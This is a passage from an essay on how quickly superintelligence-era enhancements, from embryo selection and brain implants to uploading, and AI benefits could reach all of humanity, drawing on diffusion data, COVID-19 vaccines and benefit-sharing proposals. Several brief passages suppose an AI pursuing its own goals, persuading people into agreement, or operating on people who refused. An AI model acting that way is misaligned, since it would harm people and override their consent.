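Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already have their embryos sequenced and choose between them with a genetic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of DNA variants. Suppose the score accounts for 10% of the variation in IQ across a population. Embryos of the same parents vary about half as much, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the embryo with the highest score then gives:

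gain = 1.54 × 15 × √(0.10 / 2) ≈ 5 points

A score that accounted for half of the variation would raise the gain to between 11 and 12 points. Both figures assume ten embryos that could each become a healthy baby, and many couples have fewer. Current scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' volunteers, who were mostly European.

Gene editing could in principle go further, by changing hundreds of variants in one embryo. But researchers often don't know which of several neighbouring variants has the effect, and editing tools make unintended changes. AI may solve both problems, but no one would know how well the editing had worked until the child grew up. Editing an adult's brain is harder, because the change has to reach billions of cells and many of the relevant genes have already had their effect.

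This route is too slow for the fast scenario. About 130 million babies are born each year, so even if every one of them had the enhancement from tomorrow, there would be 2.6 billion enhanced people in twenty years, less than a third of humanity, and the oldest would be 20. In practice, fewer than one baby in a hundred is conceived through IVF. The delay would, however, make a lasting genetic upper class less likely if everyone else got access within a generation, because the first enhanced children would hardly have started work before others caught up.

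### Brain implants

An implanted brain-computer interface records electrical signals from nerve cells through electrodes in or on the brain. Software learns which patterns go with the movement or speech sound the person intends, and uses them to move a cursor or robotic hand, or to produce a synthetic voice. Some systems also send signals into the brain, for instance to produce a feeling of touch.

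Few people have a brain-computer implant. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 67 people in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023. By June 2026 the researcher Mariska Vansteensel put the number at around 150, according to The Executive Brief's *Neuronal implants jump from 67 to ~150 people*. The number has since grown, mostly in China, where about 120 people have lived with an implant for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026). One company, StairMed, accounts for 42 implantations, according to 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026). Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* (2026). Including smaller programmes, the world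 total is probably near 200, or one person in 40 million.

In March 2026 China became the first country to approve such an implant for sale. The device, NEO, helps people with injured spinal cords move their hands. Surgeons had fitted 14 commercially by 5 December. Yicai Global reports that a year after surgery, 81% of participants had significantly better use of their arms and hands even without the external equipment. The first commercial recipient can now pick up objects and pour water using a powered glove.

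*Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best brain implants let people write about as fast as others type on a smartphone. This is a great gain for paralysed people but doesn't help healthy people, who can already type to an AI and read its answer. An implant would make a healthy person more intelligent only if it improved memory or reasoning directly, and nobody knows enough about how a brain represents an idea to write one in. The patterns of brain activity also differ from person to person, so engineers can't decode them once and use the result for everyone.

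The safety record is short as well. BrainGate, an American research programme, followed 14 people for a total of about 33 years of use. Xing and colleagues report 68 harmful events that investigators attributed to the device or the procedure, six of them serious. About half of these events were skin problems around the wound or the connector, which newer wireless implants avoid. Implants also don't always last. A woman in Utrecht used hers at home for almost seven years, until her control over it became unreliable. For much of that time, it was her only way to start a conversation.

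### Eight billion operations

Even if a superintelligence solved all these problems and designed an implant that made any healthy adult far more intelligent, someone would still have to put it in each person. Surgeons worldwide perform roughly 300 million operations a year. If they did nothing but fit implants at that rate, eight billion operations would take about 27 years.

The world has fewer than 100,000 neurosurgeons. Even 100,000, each fitting four brain implants a day for 250 days a year, would need 80 years to give one to all 8 billion people. Doctors could work faster with a device that needs less surgery. The company Synchron makes one that reaches the brain through a vein, and many more doctors have the skills to implant it.

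Robots would change these figures greatly. Neuralink already uses one, but only for part of the operation. In the first patient, according to Vance's *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circle of skull and the robot then sewed the electrode threads into the brain. Suppose a robot could do everything, including preparing the patient and cleaning the room, in just under two and a half hours. Working around the clock, it could do ten implants a day.

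| Who operates | Implants a year | Time for eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 neurosurgeons, four a day each | 100 million | 80 years |
| All surgeons, doing nothing else | 300 million | 27 years |
| 2.2 million robots, ten a day each | 8 billion | 1 year |
| 27 million robots, ten a day each | 99 billion | 1 month |

Two million robots is within the range that Denain and Rivière think humanoid makers could produce in a single year by the end of 2030, although a robot that can open skulls safely would be harder to build. The surgery need not take decades, but it would take years, because the robots, eight billion implants and millions of sterile rooms would have to be made first. Doing all the surgery in a month instead of a year would take twelve times as many robots, and they would have little use afterward.

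Surgery on all eight billion people would also seriously harm eight million of them if one operation in a thousand went badly wrong, which would be an excellent record for brain surgery. A responsible programme would start with a few thousand volunteers and wait to see how they fared, leaving most of the robots idle in the meantime. If anyone could build molecular machines that travelled to the brain through the blood, people could avoid surgery.

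### Uploading

The most radical proposal, which offers far larger gains than any drug, is to copy a brain into a computer. In the usual version, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every connection between nerve cells. They then simulate the whole network. If it worked, the simulation would think like the original person, but engineers could run it faster, copy it and experiment with improvements.

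In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has some 86 billion, over 600,000 times as many. Images of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes, and one person's whole brain is more than a million times larger. A wiring map also leaves out things a simulation needs, such as how strong each connection is and how it changes as a person learns. Researchers have had a map of a roundworm's 302 nerve cells since 1986, but the map alone has not been enough to predict how the worm behaves.

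Supplying enough chips to run the uploads would also be difficult. Robert Bradbury estimated in 2001 that a brain performs at least 10¹⁶ operations a second. A leading AI chip performs about 10¹⁵, so each upload would need at least ten chips, and eight billion uploads would need at least 80 billion. Chipmakers sell such chips by the million. More efficient simulations might need far fewer, but nobody yet knows how much of the brain's detail they could leave out.

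The scanning also destroys the brain, so each person would have to decide whether the upload would be them or only a copy. Many would refuse for that reason alone. A superintelligence with molecular machines might record a living brain without harming it, so how soon people could be uploaded depends almost entirely on how soon those machines could be built.

### Rush or reluctance

People on the 2001 mailing list disagreed about how fast enhancement would spread if one of these routes worked well. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, expected a "swell", a broad change across society that might take quite some time. Samantha Atkins (2001), in *Repent, for the End of the World is near*, replied that enhanced people would soon be so far ahead, and the technology so much cheaper, that enhancement would spread extremely quickly. Atkins preferred gradual enhancement to the fast path through AI,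 but she thought that even this would stop being gradual once people could see what it did.

Deep brain stimulation shows how slowly a useful implant can spread. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. American regulators approved it in 1997, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, has paid for it nationally since 2003. Jha and colleagues report that only 1 to 2% of eligible American patients have the operation each year. (They later treat this as the share of patients who ever get it, but a yearly rate would add up to a larger share over time.) At 2% a year, half of a fixed group of patients would have the implant after about 34 years, and at 1%, after about 69. Doctors have good evidence that it works, but patients fear surgery, few centres perform it, and Black patients have been much less likely than white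 ones to get it.

Atkins could fairly answer that relief from a tremor gives nobody an advantage over other people. If enhanced applicants won all the good jobs, people might queue for an operation they now dislike. Most Americans support implants for treating disease but oppose them for enhancement, according to Jha and colleagues, but no implant yet makes anyone smarter, so people are judging something they have never seen. Competition for jobs could also turn people against the technology, since parents who felt forced to choose between brain surgery for a teenager and a life of unemployment might well vote to ban it.

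Even people willing to get a brain implant would need time to adapt to it. Adults who receive a cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve, usually take months to make good sense of what they hear. A device that added a new kind of memory would probably take at least as much practice. People would also need time to trust a device that sits inside their heads, especially if it was designed by an AI whose reasoning nobody could follow. A sensible person might wait a few years to see how the early users fared.

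These delays are a much bigger problem for the claim that an AI could enhance everyone within months than they would be for enhancing most people within a decade. Even if 95% of humanity accepted at once, 400 million people would still refuse. About two billion people are children under 15, and someone else would have to decide for them. An AI could reach everyone quickly only by operating on people who had refused.

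## How long new technology takes to reach everyone

Billions of people wait years for new technology they want, even though most of it requires no surgery. Yudkowsky expected the last hunter-gatherers to become transhuman on the same day as him. In the discussion Hanson organised in 1998, several people had already argued that the rest of society would slow things down, even if the AI worked perfectly.

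### Friction, viscosity and shear

Gregory Benford predicted that most of humanity would take no part, because "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. In physics, a quantity may run to infinity only because an equation leaves out friction. Suppose x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x². It becomes infinite at time 1. With a little resistance, the equation might be:

dx/dt = x² − 0.001x³

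Now x levels off at 1,000. Benford had ordinary kinds of resistance in mind. Equipment and power supplies fail, and people who fall behind envy those ahead and may attack them. Anyone who got far ahead would still have to deal with everyone else to get physical necessities.

His argument does not establish how large the effect is. In the example, x still grows a thousandfold, and it passes 500 at almost the same time as it would have become infinite without friction. Friction prevents infinite growth, but hardly anyone expects that. Whether it also keeps the technology from reaching most people depends on how strong it is and whom it holds back.

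Max More thought a superintelligence would need money and other people's cooperation, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Companies had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to rebuild their procedures around the machines. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with faster change than ever before but no sudden break. He thought physical change could be quicker if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before the superintelligence. He also assumed that the AI would ask for cooperation, which the AI in the 2001 story does not do.

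Hal Finney, a programmer on the same mailing list, thought laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead, others would hang back, and others would try to hold society together. He called this "social shear", after the strain in a material when forces push neighbouring parts in opposite directions, and warned that it often ends in catastrophe. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than anyone could implement. He was right about the past, but the strain could still get much worse if ideas came ten times as fast.

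Anders Sandberg asked whether inventions arrive faster than they spread. If they do, the gaps between groups grow. Suppose the leaders' technology doubles in power every D years, and everyone else gets it L years later. The leaders are then ahead by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

If technology doubles every 20 years and followers lag the leaders by ten years, the leaders are ahead by a factor of 1.4. If technology doubled every year and the lag stayed at ten years, they would be ahead by a factor of about a thousand. Keeping the gap at 1.4 would require cutting the lag to six months. The followers would still gain enormously, since their technology would also double every year. Most people can therefore benefit even as the gap grows, though a growing gap might make the leaders too powerful for anyone else to bargain with.

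Sandberg also described forces that close gaps. People can sell or teach what they know without losing it, and their neighbours become better customers when they are better informed. He gave the example of the mobile phone, which Swedes in the 1980s called the "yuppie's teddy bear". By 1998 so many Swedes owned one that it was no longer a sign of wealth.

### The last tenth

In 2001, Atkins expected falling costs to spread enhancement very quickly, and AI or nanotechnology to spread it even faster. She thought it mattered little whether a few people advanced first or the masses advanced together, because the result would be "substantially the same". But the order affects how long people outside the first group have to wait.

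| Technology | Available since | Share of humanity with it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1882 | 92% (2024) |
| Mobile phone | around 1980 | 84% of people aged 10 and over (2026) |
| Internet | around 1990 | 76% (2026) |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | about 10% use it each week (October 2025) |

Atkins was right that newer technologies spread faster. The Internet reached three-quarters of humanity in under 40 years. In the early 1920s, 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, most American homes still had no electricity. Mobile phones succeeded in large part because prices fell from the $3,995 that Motorola charged for its first handheld model.

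But "everyone" includes the people who are hardest to reach. The spread of a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast as users show it to others, then slow again as few people remain without it. The simplest version is:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date when half of people have the technology, and k determines how fast it spreads. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/k years, and going from 90% to 99.9% takes another 4.7/k. A technology that takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% of people would therefore need almost eleven more to reach 99.9%, which would still leave eight million people without it.

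Access to electricity is spreading more slowly than this curve. Tracking SDG7's *Access to Electricity* puts the share of people with access at 87% in 2015 and 91.9% in 2024. An S-curve through those two points would reach about 94% in 2030, but the projection on current trends is only 92.5%. According to the World Bank (2026), 655 million people still have no electricity, over 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa. SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* reports that 89 million people gained access in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million, presumably in large part because the population grew in places without power. At that rate, reaching everyone would take 57 years.

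Government money can help a technology reach the people who still lack it. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because power companies saw little profit in running wires to scattered customers. After the federal government began lending money for rural lines, the share rose to about nine in ten by the early 1950s. A cheaper invention can also make the older infrastructure unnecessary, as mobile phones did in countries with few telephone wires. Cheap enough solar panels and batteries could do the same for villages far from the grid.

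Most people who don't use the Internet live within reach of a mobile network that would let them. The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, counts 6.3 billion people online and 2 billion offline. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), a news report on the same figures, adds that 97% of people are covered by at least a 3G network. At most about 250 million people therefore lack coverage, so at least 1.7 billion have it but are offline. Some are small children. Many of the others can't afford the Internet, lack the skills to use it or see no use for it. In high-income countries 93% of people use the Internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries.

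In the hopeful version of a fast takeoff, advice from an AI is the benefit that could arrive soonest. A superintelligence could send it to most of humanity within a day, but the people it didn't reach would mostly be those who need it most.

### Vaccines in eleven months

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best recent test of how fast a new technology can reach everyone, because governments spent heavily on speed. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 10 January 2020. By 13 January, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. They could move quickly because researchers had spent years studying related viruses and already knew how to hold the virus's spike protein in the right shape.

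The first volunteer received an injection on 16 March, and the final trial, with about 30,000 people, began on 27 July. American regulators authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Designing Moderna's vaccine took three of the 343 days from the sequence to authorisation, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time.

Much of the remaining time was spent testing whether the vaccine worked, which meant waiting for volunteers to catch the virus. Moderna's main analysis compared 185 cases in the placebo group with 11 in the vaccine group. Infections surged in America that autumn, so the results came sooner than they would have in a quiet season.

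Manufacturers began making Covid-19 vaccines before they had the trial results, and governments carried much of the financial risk. In 2021 health workers gave about nine billion doses, enough to have given everyone on Earth a first dose within about a year of the first authorisation. Yet at the end of that year about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. A year later, the figure for low-income countries had risen only to about a quarter.

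The reasons for the gap changed over time. At first, rich countries had bought most of the supply in advance. COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing programme, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion, partly because India, where its main supplier was based, halted most exports while infections surged at home. Later there were plenty of doses, but many arrived close to expiry. In December 2021 alone, poor countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly for that reason. Many clinics were also short of staff and freezers, and some people didn't want the vaccine.

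A superintelligence could have fixed some of these problems, perhaps by designing a vaccine that needs no freezer or matching deliveries to the clinics that could use them. It could not have ended the export ban without persuading or overruling the Indian government.

A willing and well-organised country can deliver a new technology to its people within months if supplies are ready. Israel gave a first dose of Covid-19 vaccine to half its population in a little over two months. It had secured early supplies, it is small, and its health insurers cover almost everyone and keep digital records. The world as a whole has never come close to that speed.

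### AI as normal technology

Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades, and by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the Internet. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products, adopting those products, and changing organisations and law so that everyone can benefit. Each has its own speed limit, and better AI directly speeds up only some of this work. They reject fast takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

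In slides that share the title of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories. The first factories to electrify often replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor, kept the old shafts and belts, and gained little. Large gains came only in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged their buildings to suit the flow of work.

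Narayanan also reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, in 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that "deployment is not diffusion". Companies can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people at once, but people may not use it for anything important. Almost a year after ChatGPT got "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

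These numbers are a useful corrective, but some are out of date. The guide reports that use of thinking models rose sharply once ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, so part of the obstacle was that users had to choose it themselves. It also stresses that after reaching 100 million users in two months, ChatGPT took about a year to reach 200 million. That slowdown didn't last, as OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. Organisations can change quickly too, as Anthropic did when Claude took over most of its coding, though a company that makes the tool isn't typical.

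The comparison with electricity also depends on people having to work out how to use the new technology. Factory owners took decades to find a better layout for electric motors, and an AI might shorten that search by redesigning the factory. It would not shorten the time needed to put up the new building, and it would do little about delays caused by laws. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

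Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their position on self-improvement. In 2025 they wrote that it would not lead to superintelligence, because improving an AI's design cannot remove the bottlenecks outside it. In a footnote, they conceded that they might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did come to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement. He still didn't think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

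That qualification matters because the fast scenario starts with such a discontinuity, so past rates of diffusion are weaker evidence against it than against ordinary forecasts about AI products. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about particular obstacles, such as a missing permit or a hospital that doesn't trust the software, holds up better, because whether intelligence can overcome each obstacle doesn't depend on how electricity spread.

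### Delay without a stop

Binder thinks diffusion will delay rapid growth but not stop it. He calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AI able to do all human intellectual work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects less delay than with earlier technologies, because trains needed tracks and cars needed roads, while AI workers would resemble skilled people arriving to take up jobs.

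This is a reasonable answer to Binder's question of whether the economy will eventually grow explosively. But a delay that barely affects a 25-year forecast would rule out a scenario that allows only days or months. Even skilled people, such as immigrant doctors, often have to wait before they are allowed to work. If only a few permissive countries grew rapidly, it would also remain unclear how soon people elsewhere would get the products. Binder and his opponents disagree less than it seems about whether everyone could benefit within months.

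### Looser rules as the evidence grows

Knowing where the delay comes from is useful only if someone then tries to shorten it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, complain that people who notice a bottleneck often treat it as the end of the conversation. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, they write, the next question is whether testing can become faster. They also criticise resistance that protects nobody, and give the example of opposition to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. (They are less fair to Amodei, whose prediction of a compressed century they use to illustrate a view that often ignores such bottlenecks. His essay discusses them at length.)

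Utah is testing one way to loosen rules without abandoning them. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a trial, begun on 5 October 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment to new patients who haven't seen a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and then check only a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions.

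The schedule depends on the number of patients rather than on elapsed time, so if 50 people a day signed up, the AI would pass both thresholds in ten days. A regulator that used this approach everywhere could move about as fast as the evidence came in and run hundreds of such pilots at once.

The number of patients also limits what the pilot can reveal. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing even one case among the first 500 would be:

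1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

That is probably acceptable for acne creams. For a drug that might damage the heart, regulators would want many more patients. If a harm takes years to appear, they would have to wait regardless of how many patients there were. Staged approval removes delays caused by habitual caution, but not the time needed to learn a drug's effects.

### Who controls the supply

The discussion so far has been about how quickly a technology could reach everyone if the people in charge of it wanted that, but they may not want it.

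The owner of a valuable product may charge more than most people can pay. From 1996, combinations of drugs turned HIV from a fatal infection into a manageable one for patients in rich countries, at a price of $10,000 or more a year. Early in 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a version for $350 a year, but the lower price wasn't enough by itself. At the end of 2002, only about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking such drugs, out of more than four million who needed them. Now more than 30 million people worldwide take them, largely because foreign donors paid for treatment in the poorest countries. The drugs existed and were cheap to make, so the delay came mostly from prices, patents, weak health services and a lack of donors.

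Governments can also stop a technology from spreading abroad. Binder notes that, days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the American government temporarily placed export controls on it because of its hacking abilities. A government might have good reasons for such controls, since an AI that designs medicines may also be able to design weapons, but people abroad would still lose access to the medicines.

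An AI with its own goals might give people nothing. In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom thought a superintelligence could have the sole purpose of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one. He expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Many researchers now think such mistakes are easy to make. Even a superintelligence that did what its creators wanted would share the benefits only as widely as they chose.

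Automation could make that choice less generous by weakening everyone else's bargaining position. Binder warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". He argues that governments have had to listen to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. If machines produced the wealth and did the fighting, rulers could manage without most people, as some rulers who live on oil money already do.

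Norway is a petrostate too, but it was a stable democracy long before it found oil, and it puts its oil money into a public fund now worth around $2 trillion. Pensioners in most democracies also receive a large share of public spending because they vote, even though few of them work or serve in the army. Institutions can keep sharing wealth with people whose labour nobody needs. But nobody knows how long those institutions would last if a small group controlled both the economy and the weapons. Countries that don't have them when automation arrives may find it much harder to build them afterwards.

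Sharing would at least be cheap. World output is now about $117 trillion a year. If it rose tenfold, 1% of it would give each of 8.3 billion people about $1,400 a year at today's prices, more than the international poverty line of $3 a day. But even small amounts of generosity might not come automatically. In 1970, the United Nations set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, and in 2024 they gave about 0.33%.

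### Promises to share

Because the owners may be hard to bargain with later, most proposals try to commit them in advance. Under the "windfall clause", which researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice from there up to 1%, 20% on the slice up to 10%, and half of anything above that. A company whose profits equalled 5% of world output would owe:

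1% × 0.9% + 20% × 4% ≈ 0.8% of world output

That is about $950 billion a year, or a little over $110 for each person on Earth. The clause's main attraction is that signing it costs a company almost nothing while such profits seem unlikely. But a court would have to be able to enforce it against a company that might by then be the most powerful organisation in the world.

In a 2021 essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a tax instead. The United States would tax large companies at 2.5% of their value each year, payable in shares, and private land at 2.5% of its value, then divide the proceeds among all adult citizens. He thought each might get about $13,500 a year within a decade. A tax is easier for a state to enforce than a pledge is for a charity, but the money would go only to Americans, who are about 4% of humanity. Altman later suggested giving everyone a share of an AI's computing power,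 which they could use, sell or donate.

OpenAI's history shows how weak advance promises can be. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times what they had put in, and promised everything beyond that to its nonprofit parent. The promise was meant for the case of extreme profits, but the company replaced the arrangement with ordinary shares in October 2025, before any investor had come near the cap. The nonprofit kept a stake of about 26%, which could still be worth an enormous amount.

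### Whether an AI should hurry people's consent

A superintelligence that wanted to share everything would still have to deal with people who disagree about how. It could do some of this work very fast, such as translating, drafting, looking for compromises that no diplomat had thought of, and consulting everyone affected. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can already generate 10¹³ tokens a day. At that rate, an AI could hold a 10,000-token conversation, roughly an hour of talk, with each of 8.3 billion people in a little over a week, if all of them were online.

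Reaching agreement often takes longer than drafting the text. After the unequal distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, the members of the World Health Organization decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They adopted it in May 2025, but left the details of how to share virus samples and the resulting vaccines for further talks. Countries with and without drug companies wanted different things. A cleverer mediator might have found a deal sooner, perhaps much sooner, since there is usually some arrangement that both sides prefer to no deal. But governments would still have needed time to check the agreement and persuade their voters.

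Some of that time is useful because it lets objectors come forward, journalists find mistakes and people change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on the power of AI systems are, "and should be", external to those systems. Losing this time would be most dangerous with an AI that is very good at persuasion. If it could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a quick yes from eight billion people would be poor evidence that they had really agreed.

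Waiting also harms people. If the AI had a safe cure for malaria, hundreds of thousands of people, most of them young children, would die for each year spent perfecting the consultation. It makes sense to treat offers to individuals differently from decisions that bind everybody. People can accept a medicine one at a time, as soon as there is good evidence that it works, and those who refuse give up only their own share. Rebuilding a country's economy or altering the atmosphere also affects the people who said no, and may be impossible to undo. An AI that respected people would move quickly on offers to individuals and allow months or years for decisions that bind everybody.

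Even individual offers require contact, which people in Yudkowsky's example have refused. The inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, are among the last hunter-gatherers. They drive strangers away with arrows, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary who landed there. Indian law forbids anyone to approach, partly because ordinary infections could wipe them out. An AI might remove the risk of infection, but it would still have to make contact to ask whether they wanted to become transhuman.
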